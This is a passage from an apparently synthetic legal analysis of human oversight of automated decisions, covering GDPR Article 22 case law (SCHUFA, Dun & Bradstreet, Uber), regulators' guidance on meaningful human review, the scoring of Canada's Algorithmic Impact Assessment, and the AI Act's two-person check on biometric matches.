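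The finding about refusals is the most useful of the three because someone could check it. Suppose 200 of a bank's loan applicants score below its usual cut-off. The score determines the outcome for nearly all of them if the bank refuses 196, but not if it refuses 90 and lends to the other 110 after looking at their income and savings. The Court set no percentage, so a bank that refuses 150 would be a hard case.

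The finding also concerns only poor scores. A bank may reject almost every applicant with a poor score, while its employees check the income and employment of everyone with a good score and reject many of them. The employees do real work only on the applications with good scores, so on the Court's reasoning the bank still draws strongly on the score.

Boardman and Lölfing object that the ruling rests on a "questionable premise". In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors and not to base a decision solely on the score, so they expect a lot of uncertainty. They are right about the uncertainty, but these contract terms don't refute the Wiesbaden court's finding, which was about what lenders do in practice. The CJEU answers questions of EU law on the facts that the national court supplies. If SCHUFA's customers do weigh other factors, SCHUFA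 can try to prove that in Wiesbaden. If it succeeds, the CJEU's answer would not apply to its scores.

A more serious practical difficulty is that an agency has to comply with Article 22 before it knows how its customers will use a score. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, the same score could be a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another treats it as one factor among several. Yet the GDPR requires the agency to tell people about automated decisions at an early stage, when it may not know who will buy the score. Employers, insurers and landlords may use credit scores too.

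Genicot suggests that every score from a credit agency could be treated as a decision, which would give people and agencies a clear rule. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee and describe the main factors that lowered it, however the score is later used. But this US duty is only to disclose, while classifying a score as a decision under Article 22 also prohibits it unless an exception applies. A score that hardly influences anyone would then need the same legal justification as one that settles nearly every application.

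This objection may overstate how little agencies can know. They sell scores under contract, and if they can instruct lenders to consider other factors, they can also ask how often a low score leads to a refusal. A bank could report that figure without identifying any applicant. Some lenders might lie or later change their practice, but the figure would still give the agency a reasonable basis for deciding whether Article 22 applies.

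Commentators also disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond credit. According to Boardman and Lölfing, Hamburg's data protection authority and others thought it could apply to AI-based decision systems more generally, which the two lawyers consider an overstatement. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. These views are closer than they look, because the court's reasoning does not depend on credit but does depend on how scores are used. A company that scores job applicants for employers could make decisions in the same sense, but only if someone showed that employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. Similar evidence would be needed for each market.

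### An explanation for a ten-euro contract

In Case C-203/22, the Court returned to the right to an explanation, which had been important to its SCHUFA ruling. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused to conclude or extend a ten-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had infringed the GDPR because it had not given CK enough information or adequately explained why it could not. The agency had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal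 weighting", which did not let her understand how her score was produced.

CK won, but she still did not get a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing further. CK challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, but the actual profile had led the phone company to treat her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

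An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

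On 27 February 2025, the CJEU recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for this person. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either.

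The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. To invent an example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. Such an explanation is much shorter than the expert's list and more useful to someone contesting a refusal, because it shows her which fact to check. It is less useful for checking whether the agency is telling the truth. For that, CK would need access to the profile itself, which the Court considered a separate right.

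An agency that cites trade secrets may no longer simply refuse access. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The ruling barred an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

The Court linked all of this to the right to contest a decision. Someone who does not know why software rejected her can hardly argue that it was wrong, so review on request depends on the explanation. Getting that explanation can take years. More than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour, the courts were still dealing with what the agency had to tell her.

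Nobody asked the CJEU whether refusing a phone contract costing ten euros a month was significant, and the court answered on the assumption that Article 22 covered the refusal. The judgment therefore does not establish that such a refusal always crosses the threshold. Still, it is telling that a dispute over so little money reached the EU's highest court without the threshold becoming an issue there. One possible reason is that a person without a phone contract may find it hard to look for work or use a bank account.

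### The human in name only

In the two credit cases, the automated step happened outside the company that dealt with the customer. If a company instead runs the software itself and puts its own employee at the end of the process, whether Article 22 applies depends on what that employee does. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, WP251, require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating" that involvement.

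The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, in three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In the clearest case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the drivers that the decision was final and that their accounts could not be reactivated.

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of a risk team took the final step. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. As described, this process is more careful than the one many banks use for loans.

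The court nevertheless held that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. The fourth driver lost on this point because he had a personal interview before the deactivation, which made actual human involvement plausible enough. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, summarises the court's view of Uber's human reviews as "only a symbolic act".

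Uber failed because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. An interview is good evidence of a contribution because the reviewer can learn information that the software lacked, and because there is a record of it. But the result does not require every company to hold one. Uber could presumably also have produced notes showing that an employee had checked a suspicious trip and dropped some of the accusations.

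The deactivations easily met the severity threshold. The drivers could no longer work through the app, and Uber had ended their contracts, so the effects were both significant and legal. (The EU has since adopted separate rules for platform workers.) The timing of the fourth driver's interview mattered because it took place before he lost his account. Any conversation with the other three would have come after Uber had declared its decision final.

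The Amsterdam rulings also dealt with explanations. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, that the drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated a "fraud probability score". The court largely agreed. It required the companies to provide information on the factors used and their relative weight at an aggregated level, complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Like the CJEU two years later, it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything.

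However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the broader view that the Austrian data protection authority took in 2020. The SCHUFA ruling later partly addressed his concern. If a human nearly always follows a poor score, the score can count as the decision, and the applicant can ask for an explanation of it. But if the human follows the score only most of the time, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under this provision, even though the score may be the reason she was turned down.

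### What a reviewer needs

Courts have decided few such cases, so organisations depend mostly on guidance from regulators. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on human intervention, which its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents as practical help for organisations. The guidance groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, its requirements include a manageable workload, genuine authority to override, and monitoring of how often reviewers use that authority.

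Under the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a reviewer must be able to consider relevant facts that the algorithm did not use. For example, if an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, a reviewer may quickly notice that he had a dentist's appointment. If the process leaves no room for such judgement, the decision could count as solely automated even though a person looked at it.

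The reviewer also needs at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Without it, according to the draft, she would essentially have to repeat the whole assessment to know whether the output is right. The draft suggests that a team could do the work when one person can't master both the subject and the technology. A bank employee who sees a SCHUFA score but not the factors behind it would have trouble meeting this standard. She can check the applicant's salary, but not whether the score is low because of an unpaid bill or somebody else's debt under a similar name.

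Showing reviewers more information does not always help. People tend to trust automated results too much (automation bias), and what they see first influences how they judge the rest. If the screen labels someone a potential fraudster, the reviewer starts from that suspicion. The Dutch authority cites a 2021 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that people are more likely to judge something a risk when the algorithm's result includes a risk score. In the draft, the authority also warns of the opposite tendency, that people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than they are.

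One remedy in the draft is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then compare the two decisions. Another is to mix randomly chosen people into the group the algorithm selected for investigation. A reviewer who knows that some files were chosen at random cannot safely assume that every file contains a problem.

The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and targets. In its May 2026 checklist, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

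Reviewers may also have formal authority but be unable or afraid to use it. The Dutch draft describes a manager who receives an automatic message that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change the entry. Other reviewers may know how to overrule the software but fear punishment if they are wrong. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a systematic fault, without risking reprisals. This matters when the same error affects hundreds of people, because correcting one file at a time would leave most of them waiting.

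In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. An employee who adopts a credit score therefore cannot show meaningful involvement just by signing the decision. Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU, because the UK permits most decisions made without meaningful human involvement if safeguards are in place.

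Of these documents, only the EDPS checklist makes the reviewer's role depend much on how serious the effect is. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds, it recommends that more than one person check the case independently. If the reviewers disagree, a set procedure should resolve the dispute, if necessary by referring it to senior management. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, so an institution that uses one reviewer does not break the law for that reason alone. The recommendation still adds a second severity threshold, above the one for review by a single person, but it does not distinguish money that an institution can quickly pay back from a loss that it cannot repair.

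How often reviewers overrule the software does not by itself show how well they review. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who overturns ten refusals has an override rate of one per cent. She may have corrected ten of the 50 mistakes, or she may have overturned ten correct refusals and missed every mistake. A rate close to zero could mean that the software makes very few mistakes or that nobody is reading the files.

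The EDPS therefore also recommends planting simulated errors and recording how many the operators catch and how quickly. It suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for instance ten per cent, including favourable ones. If a bank plants 20 wrong refusals and its reviewers catch four, it learns that they missed 16, which it could not have learned by checking their job descriptions or confirming that they have an override button. The planted cases must not affect real applicants. Reviewers who expect a test may also be more careful than usual, so the result may overstate how many errors they normally catch.

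In an earlier report on human oversight, the EDPS (2025) wrote that just including a human is "unlikely to prevent" wrongful or harmful outcomes. Its 2026 checklist adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until it is fixed. If reviewers correct many serious mistakes, the organisation has evidence that they are doing their job, but it also has a reason to switch the software off.

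## Canada's four impact levels and how they are scored

Canada's federal government tries to settle in advance what role a human must play in an automated decision, whereas judges in the SCHUFA and Uber cases had to work out afterwards how much software had contributed. A system's score in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) determines its impact level, and at levels III and IV an official must make the final decision.

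The directive that created this arrangement took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces it to a 2017 white paper by Michael Karlin, an employee of the Treasury Board Secretariat. The Secretariat has since revised the directive several times, because it requires a review every two years.

### Whom the directive binds

About 97 federal institutions must apply the directive to any system they developed or bought after 1 April 2020 that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to Canada, hiring a public servant and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive protects businesses, federal employees and foreigners living abroad, among others.

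The directive does not cover an older system until the department modifies it significantly. In its guide to the directive's scope, the Government of Canada counts improving analytical capabilities or adding a new group of clients as significant, but not installing a security patch. The directive also covers a pilot project if its results contribute to decisions about real clients.

The directive has some large gaps. The law that established the Canada Revenue Agency puts it outside the directive, although its tax decisions affect almost every adult in the country. National security systems are also outside, and for those the government only encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Provinces and private companies have their own rules, so a Canadian bank's automated system for refusing loans has no impact level. According to Chambers' *Doing Business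 In* (2026), Bill C-36, a privacy bill that the government tabled in June 2026, would impose some obligations on automated decision-making but deliberately leaves out AI as such.

A directive is also weaker than a statute, because it is an instruction from the government to its own officials. Mabkhout explains that such instructions generally create no rights for outsiders, and that officials who ignore them face administrative rather than judicial consequences. If software refuses a woman's application when an official should have decided it, she probably cannot win in court just by showing that the department broke the directive. She can challenge the refusal itself, for instance as arbitrary or unreasonable, and a court may then consider the directive indirectly.

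### One grade for the whole system

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It then has to publish the final version. The impact level applies to every decision the system makes or supports, favourable or not, until the department completes a new assessment.

The directive therefore grades systems, not individual decisions. For example, a level II program that handles applications for a small business grant may refuse all of them without an official reading any. A wrong refusal might set most applicants back a few weeks but force one who needed the money for rent to close her shop. Her case would still be level II, even though the effect on her was worse.

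Grading a system before launch lets the department know in advance whether it needs staff to make the decisions. It also means that applicants do not have to prove how badly a refusal would hurt them to get a human to look at their files.

Level III is also more expensive than level II, because a human must make every final decision. If a system receives 100,000 applications a year and an official needs ten minutes for each, level III requires almost 17,000 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time employees. The requirement covers approvals as well as refusals, so a department that expected to automate the easy approvals has a strong reason to hope for level II.

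### The levels in the 2023 text

The 2023 text of the directive describes each level by the size of the likely impact, and adds how reversible and long-lasting that impact will often be. It covers impacts on rights; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health or well-being; economic interests; and ecosystems.

| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system | Outside experts |
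|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | Software or a human | No special approval | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software or a human | No special approval | At least one |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The deputy head | At least one |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board | At least two |

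The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so ministers have to agree before a level IV system may operate. A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

At levels III and IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also required "specific human intervention points" during the process, so a signature at the end would not be enough. Employees had to complete training courses at both levels. At level IV, the courses had to be recurring and the department needed a way to verify that employees had completed them. The human role was otherwise the same at both levels, and the Secretariat did not require a second official's agreement, more time or a lower workload for level IV decisions.

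The descriptions combine severity, reversibility and duration, which often go together but don't have to. A department that wrongly suspends a family's income support for ten days may cause serious hardship, but the suspension is brief and the department can pay the money back. Wrongly rejecting someone's application for a training course may cause a moderate loss, but the applicant can't take the course later if it never runs again. Neither case fits neatly into a row of the table. The 2023 text has no rule for which description prevails when they conflict. Departments must apply the requirements "as determined by" the AIA, so in practice the level depends on the score.

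### What changed in June 2025

The Treasury Board Secretariat amended the directive on 24 June 2025, so the wording in the table is no longer current. It is still useful because it shows most clearly what the levels were meant to capture.

The amendment followed a fourth review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), set out plans to improve compliance, strengthen protections for clients and assess impacts more thoroughly. They also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. Departments would not need to calculate an impact level for a use on that list.

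The detailed draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have redefined all four levels to cover the risks of the system's operating context and data as well as the impact of the decision. Level IV, for example, would have combined a very risky context and very risky data with "very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts". The draft kept the main division between the levels, allowing software to decide at levels I and II and requiring a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It added that at levels I and II, humans should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.

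This draft was a proposal and is not a reliable guide to what the government adopted. For example, the draft has the peer review requirement in subsection 6.3.6, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* places it in subsection 6.3.7 of the directive.

The government's descriptions of the AIA are better evidence of how its approach has changed. In an earlier version of its page on the tool, the Government of Canada wrote that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the levels. On the current page, last modified in May 2026, it writes that levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, the context of the system and the risk of its data. The government now presents reversibility as one consideration among several, though it still uses four levels, and human involvement still increases with the level.

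That is arguably a more honest description. The scoring had never worked the way the earlier page suggested.

### From answers to a score

The current AIA has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The department's total, as a percentage of that maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

| Area of risk | Maximum in the earlier version | Maximum in the current version |
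|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 126 | 169 |

A system needs 87 points to be clearly at level III. (With 86 points it would have 50.9%, which lies between the two published bands unless the tool rounds up.)

The most serious answers to every question about the decision and its impact cannot put a system at level III on their own. They score 8 points for the decision and 52 for the impact, a total of 60 out of 169, or 36%. That puts the system at level II, where the department may leave the decisions to software. Reaching level III would take at least 27 more points from other areas. The earlier version gave a similar result, with 49 of 126 points, or 39%.

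An ordinary system could not get even 60 points. The only scored question about the decision is which fields it concerns, such as social assistance, immigration or employment. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), this question has eight boxes, including one for "other", and the department may tick as many as apply. Since the maximum is eight points, each box is presumably worth one. A system that only decides on disability benefits would then get one point for the decision, as would a system that only issues fishing licences.

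Besides the effects of the decision, the impact area also covers whether the project will have major consequences for the department's own staff, whether one part of the organisation uses a system that another part developed, and whether the department has tested the system with people who have different disabilities. These are sensible things to know, but some have little to do with how badly a refusal affects the person who receives it.

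Full marks for the system, the algorithm and the data alone come to 17 + 15 + 55 = 87 points, exactly enough for level III. An opaque program that processes highly classified information from many sources could therefore require a human to make the final decision, almost regardless of what is being decided. No real system is likely to get full marks in all three areas, but few would get full marks for impact either.

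A good argument for counting technical features is that risk depends on how likely a mistake is as well as how much damage it does. A program that nobody can explain, running on poor data, is more likely to make mistakes. A department may reasonably think that a simple program applying well-tested rules to accurate records needs less supervision.

The AIA adds points for a program's technical features to points for the harm its mistakes could cause. A program whose mistakes hardly matter can therefore collect enough technical points to need a human for every case, while a simple program can stay at level II even if a mistake would be disastrous for the person concerned. The simple program may make very few mistakes, but level II doesn't require an official to review its decisions before they take effect.

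### The discount for good safeguards

The AIA also has 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department scores at least 80% of these points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from its risk score.

A system with a risk score of 99 has 59% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. The discount lowers its score to 84.15, or 49.8%, which moves it to level II. The same happens to every score from 87 to 99. A level III system that scores 102 or more stays at level III even with the discount.

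A department can earn the discount without any points for consultation, because the other measures are worth 67 points. These measures include audit trails and a process for clients to challenge a decision. That process is valuable, but it begins after the decision has been made, and the points a department gets for it can help remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

The government states on the same page that implementing the measures required at a given level does not change the level. This is compatible with the discount because the score counts only the safeguards that the department reports in the questionnaire. Any that it introduces later are counted when it completes a new assessment.

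### How much "irreversible" counts

The AIA does at least require departments to classify the effects of a decision as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, in the 2025 wording. Departments must separately state how long the effects could last, from "brief" to "perpetual". They must also explain these answers and describe the risks they identified and the measures they have in place.

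The tool's code is open source, and its documentation, *aia eia js*, explains that the developers weighted the answers so the program could calculate a score. In one 2023 assessment, the answer "reversible" scored one point. If each step up the scale adds another point, "irreversible" scores four. That assumption fits the totals reasonably well. Eight of the impact questions have four graded answers, so at four points each they would account for 32 of the 52 points in that area.

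On this assumption, changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds three points, or 1.8% of the maximum. That would raise a system from level II to level III only if it already had 84, 85 or 86 points. Changing the duration from brief to perpetual would add another three points, so moving from the most harmless to the most serious answers on both questions would raise the result by less than four percentage points.

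Even if "irreversible" scored ten points instead of four, switching to that answer would add only nine points, or 5.3%, and most systems would stay at the same level. Irreversibility would be decisive only if it carried a much heavier weight or if this answer led straight to level III.

The eight graded questions cover reversibility, duration, the impacts on rights, dignity and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, and the consequences of wrongly including or overlooking someone. A department that chose the gravest answer to all eight would score 32 points. One more point for the field of the decision would make 33, or about 20% of the maximum, which is level I. A real system would collect points in other areas too, but little of the total score depends on what happens to the person.

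The government also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which for reversibility is "reversible". A department that has never examined what happens to the people it refuses therefore gets the same score on that question as one that has followed them for years and found that it could correct its mistakes.

The effect could be considerable if a department knew little about its clients. On the assumed weights, choosing the lowest answer instead of the highest on all eight graded questions lowers the score by 24 points, or 14% of the maximum. Treating an unknown effect as irreversible until the department has evidence would sometimes require a human decision without good reason, but it would give departments an incentive to find out. Under the present rule, a department that investigates can only keep its score or raise it.

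### From work permits to refugees

A published assessment gave a federal system for work-permit applications an ordinary result of 52 points, which put it at level II. On the earlier 126-point scale, that score was 41% of the maximum and 13 points short of level III. On the current scale, it is 31% of the maximum and 35 points short.

A wrongly refused work permit can have lasting effects, because even if the government reconsiders and issues the permit three months later, the employer may have hired somebody else. Suppose the department first described the effects as reversible and brief, and a reviewer then persuaded it that they were irreversible and perpetual. On the assumed weights, the score would rise from 52 to 58. The system would stay at level II on either scale, so the directive would still not require an official to make the final decision.

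Refugee sponsorship is a harder test, because a wrong refusal may leave a family in danger. A department might develop software to recommend which sponsorship applications to refuse. The software might score one point for the field of the decision and, at worst, all 52 for impact, for a total of 53, or 31%. If the algorithm were also secret, hard to explain and still learning while in use, the software might score all 15 points for its algorithm too, which would raise the total to 68, or 40%.

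The software would still need 19 more points to reach level III, or 34 more if the department earned the discount. It could well get them, because refugee files contain sensitive personal information, long written statements and documents from several sources, which all affect the data score. The AIA might therefore require a human to decide these cases, which most people would consider the right result. The requirement would result partly from the danger to the family and partly from the kind of documents in the file.

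The same is true of facial recognition in a passport office. The scope guide's examples of systems covered by the directive include software that uses face matching to select people for additional scrutiny. In the questionnaire, the office would have to report that the software recognises images and analyses unstructured data. Those answers are the same whether a false match delays an applicant's holiday or prevents her from reaching her father before he dies. Only the impact questions could reflect the difference, but the office has to answer them once for all its applicants.

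### Who checks the answers

The department that wants to automate completes its own AIA. Outside experts must then review any system at level II, III or IV before it goes into production.

Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review, reviewers examine the AIA first. They compare the answers with the other documents, confirm the impact level and report any discrepancies. If the department has to correct its answers, the review should stop until the reviewers and the department have resolved the problem. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review, and reviewers must state in the final report whether the assigned level is valid.

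The review is a check on careless or convenient answers. A reviewer who knows the immigration system can point out that a job offer rarely lasts as long as an appeal, and ask why the department chose "reversible". The department then has to publish the review, or at least a plain-language summary, so others can see the criticism.

The check has limits, though. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide recommends experts from outside the department and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. More importantly, reviewers confirm the level mostly by confirming the answers. If every answer is correct and the points come to 36%, the system is at level II. A reviewer who thinks this level is too low may describe it as a major issue but cannot add points.

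Level I systems do not need a peer review, so if a department underestimates a system's effects so badly that it ends up at level I, no outside expert has to check the assessment. Someone would have to notice the published assessment and complain, or the department would have to find the error when it next updates the AIA.

Departments also have little guidance on what satisfies the requirements for a system's impact level. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, later told members of Parliament that departments had looked for standards to meet, but that nobody had developed them (openparliament.ca). At level III, an official must make the final decision, but the 2023 text does not specify how long the official should spend on it or how the department should check that they aren't simply accepting every recommendation.

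### The case for keeping the score

These weaknesses are visible because the government publishes the tool's questions, the maximum score for each area and the percentage at which each level begins. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the questionnaire, is free for anyone to use, displays the score with an explanation and lets users save their answers for later. A journalist or an advocacy group that doubts a department's assessment can enter the published answers, change the ones that seem wrong and see whether the level changes.

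The reasoning behind a classification is much harder to examine under a general standard. A bank that considers its automated refusals insignificant under Article 22 of the GDPR does not have to publish a scored assessment explaining why, so its customers may never see its reasoning.

A score also makes systems easier to compare. If two departments use similar software for similar benefits, and one reports effects that are "difficult to reverse" while the other reports "reversible", at least one of them should explain its answer. Comparisons work best when the assessments use the same version of the AIA. A score of 65 points was level III when the maximum was 126, but it is level II now that the maximum is 169.

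Finally, a department must act on a high score. At Level III, an official must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. A written assessment without a number might describe the same dangers more accurately, but a department could file it and let the software decide. Because these requirements follow automatically from the score, the weights matter a great deal, and the government can change them without abandoning the method. It has already increased the maximum for the system area from 0 to 17 points, and it could give reversibility more weight in the same way.

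## Two people to confirm a biometric match: the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to software that identifies people without their active involvement. It requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't depend on a score, whereas a Canadian passport office that uses facial recognition has to complete the AIA before it knows whether an official must make the final decision.

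Neither the GDPR nor the Canadian directive requires a second person, however serious the decision.

### What the two people have to do

Under the text on the European Commission's page, the organisation using the system may take "no action or decision" based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

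Suppose a shopping centre's camera system matches a woman to the photograph of a convicted shoplifter (assuming the centre may lawfully run such a system). Two trained employees each compare the images. If one confirms the match and the other is unsure, the guards may not approach her on the basis of the match. They may still approach her for another reason, such as seeing her put a bottle in her bag.

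The word "action" makes the rule broader than the GDPR's. Following the visitor around the shop or asking for her name would hardly count as a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, but both are actions based on the identification.

The rule is also meant to work through the product's design. Article 14(5) requires the system's oversight measures to ensure that nobody acts on a match before two people have confirmed it. The developer must either build those measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. A developer could, for example, keep the alert off the guards' phones until two employees have confirmed the match from separate accounts. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations using the system must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority and support they need.

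*Recital 73* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, but makes the check fairly easy to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically.

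It is therefore uncertain how separate the two verifications must be. One joint signature would not be enough, but neither the article nor the recital expressly forbids showing the second employee that the first has already confirmed the match. A log of two clicks also does not show whether the second employee studied the faces or trusted a colleague.

### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, which appear in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines these systems by what they do, regardless of the technique or type of biometric data, so voice recognition systems can be covered as well as facial recognition systems.

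The rule does not cover ordinary identity verification. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the exclusion for systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is "the person he or she claims to be". Examples include unlocking a phone with one's face and a roadside check in which a police officer compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's identity card. In both cases, the software checks whether one person matches a stored record instead of searching a database for a name.

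Recital 17 justifies excluding verification on the grounds that its impact is likely to be minor compared with that of systems that may process the data of many people without their involvement. This reasoning is based on the number of people and their lack of involvement, and largely leaves out how badly a mistake can affect one of them. If a bank's face check repeatedly fails to recognise a customer, she may be unable to pay her rent, yet Article 14(5) does not require anyone to look at the result.

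The examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* page show where the line falls in practice.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras in a stadium, with faces compared to a database after an incident | A camera at the stadium entrance that visitors step in front of, used to detect people on a blacklist |
| Searching for a burglar's identity with an image from a camera on private property | Face or fingerprint access to a home or office |
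| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive | A corridor that recognises registered visitors, while staff may eject everyone else |

Read literally, the Act requires two people to confirm the match before an archivist labels an old clip with a politician's name. It doesn't require this for a football fan whom the entrance camera confuses with a banned hooligan, so he may be turned away without that check. The fan loses more, but he would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and argue that missing a game affects him about as much as a change in his legal position.

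Such results are hard to avoid when a rule is triggered by the type of technology used. Where the rule applies, it applies whether the match leads to a polite question or an arrest. The advantages are that the shopping centre can't escape the check by describing its matches as unimportant, as a Canadian department might in its questionnaire, and the visitor doesn't have to prove that being stopped was serious.

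The drawback is that the number of reviewers stays at two however much is at stake. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, so a regulator could expect more oversight of a system used to arrest people than of one used to sort archive footage. But it sets no number or further threshold, so an organisation planning its staffing will probably treat two as enough.

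### Where a law can lift the requirement

The second part of Article 14(5) removes the two-person requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers" it disproportionate. A law has to provide for the exemption, so a police force cannot decide on its own that two reviewers are too many. But the Act contains no criteria for when the check becomes disproportionate, and Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of these four areas.

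Requiring a second reviewer would sometimes be a problem. If a station camera picks out an abducted child, officers may have only a minute or two before the train leaves. A small border post may have only one trained employee on duty at night.

Those are good reasons for an exception in emergencies, or for letting the second person work from another office, which Recital 73 already seems to allow. They are weaker reasons for exempting a whole field. A national law could exempt even a detective's database search with a photograph from last month's burglary, although the detective can usually wait for a colleague to look at the result.

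A false match in the four areas can also lead to detention, deportation or the refusal of asylum, which are some of the most serious consequences it can have. A country that uses the exemption fully would require two people to confirm a match in the broadcaster's archive, but not a match that leads to an arrest. The legislature singled out this technology because wrong matches can do serious harm, but the exemption lets governments remove the check where that harm is likely to be greatest.

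### What still binds the police

Police must still follow other rules if a law lifts the two-person check. These rules depend on whether the system works live or searches existing material.

For live identification in publicly accessible places, Article 5 starts from a prohibition. The version in Mishcon's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* allows the police to use it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

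- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the offences listed in Annex II, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

A country must also have passed a law permitting such use. Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

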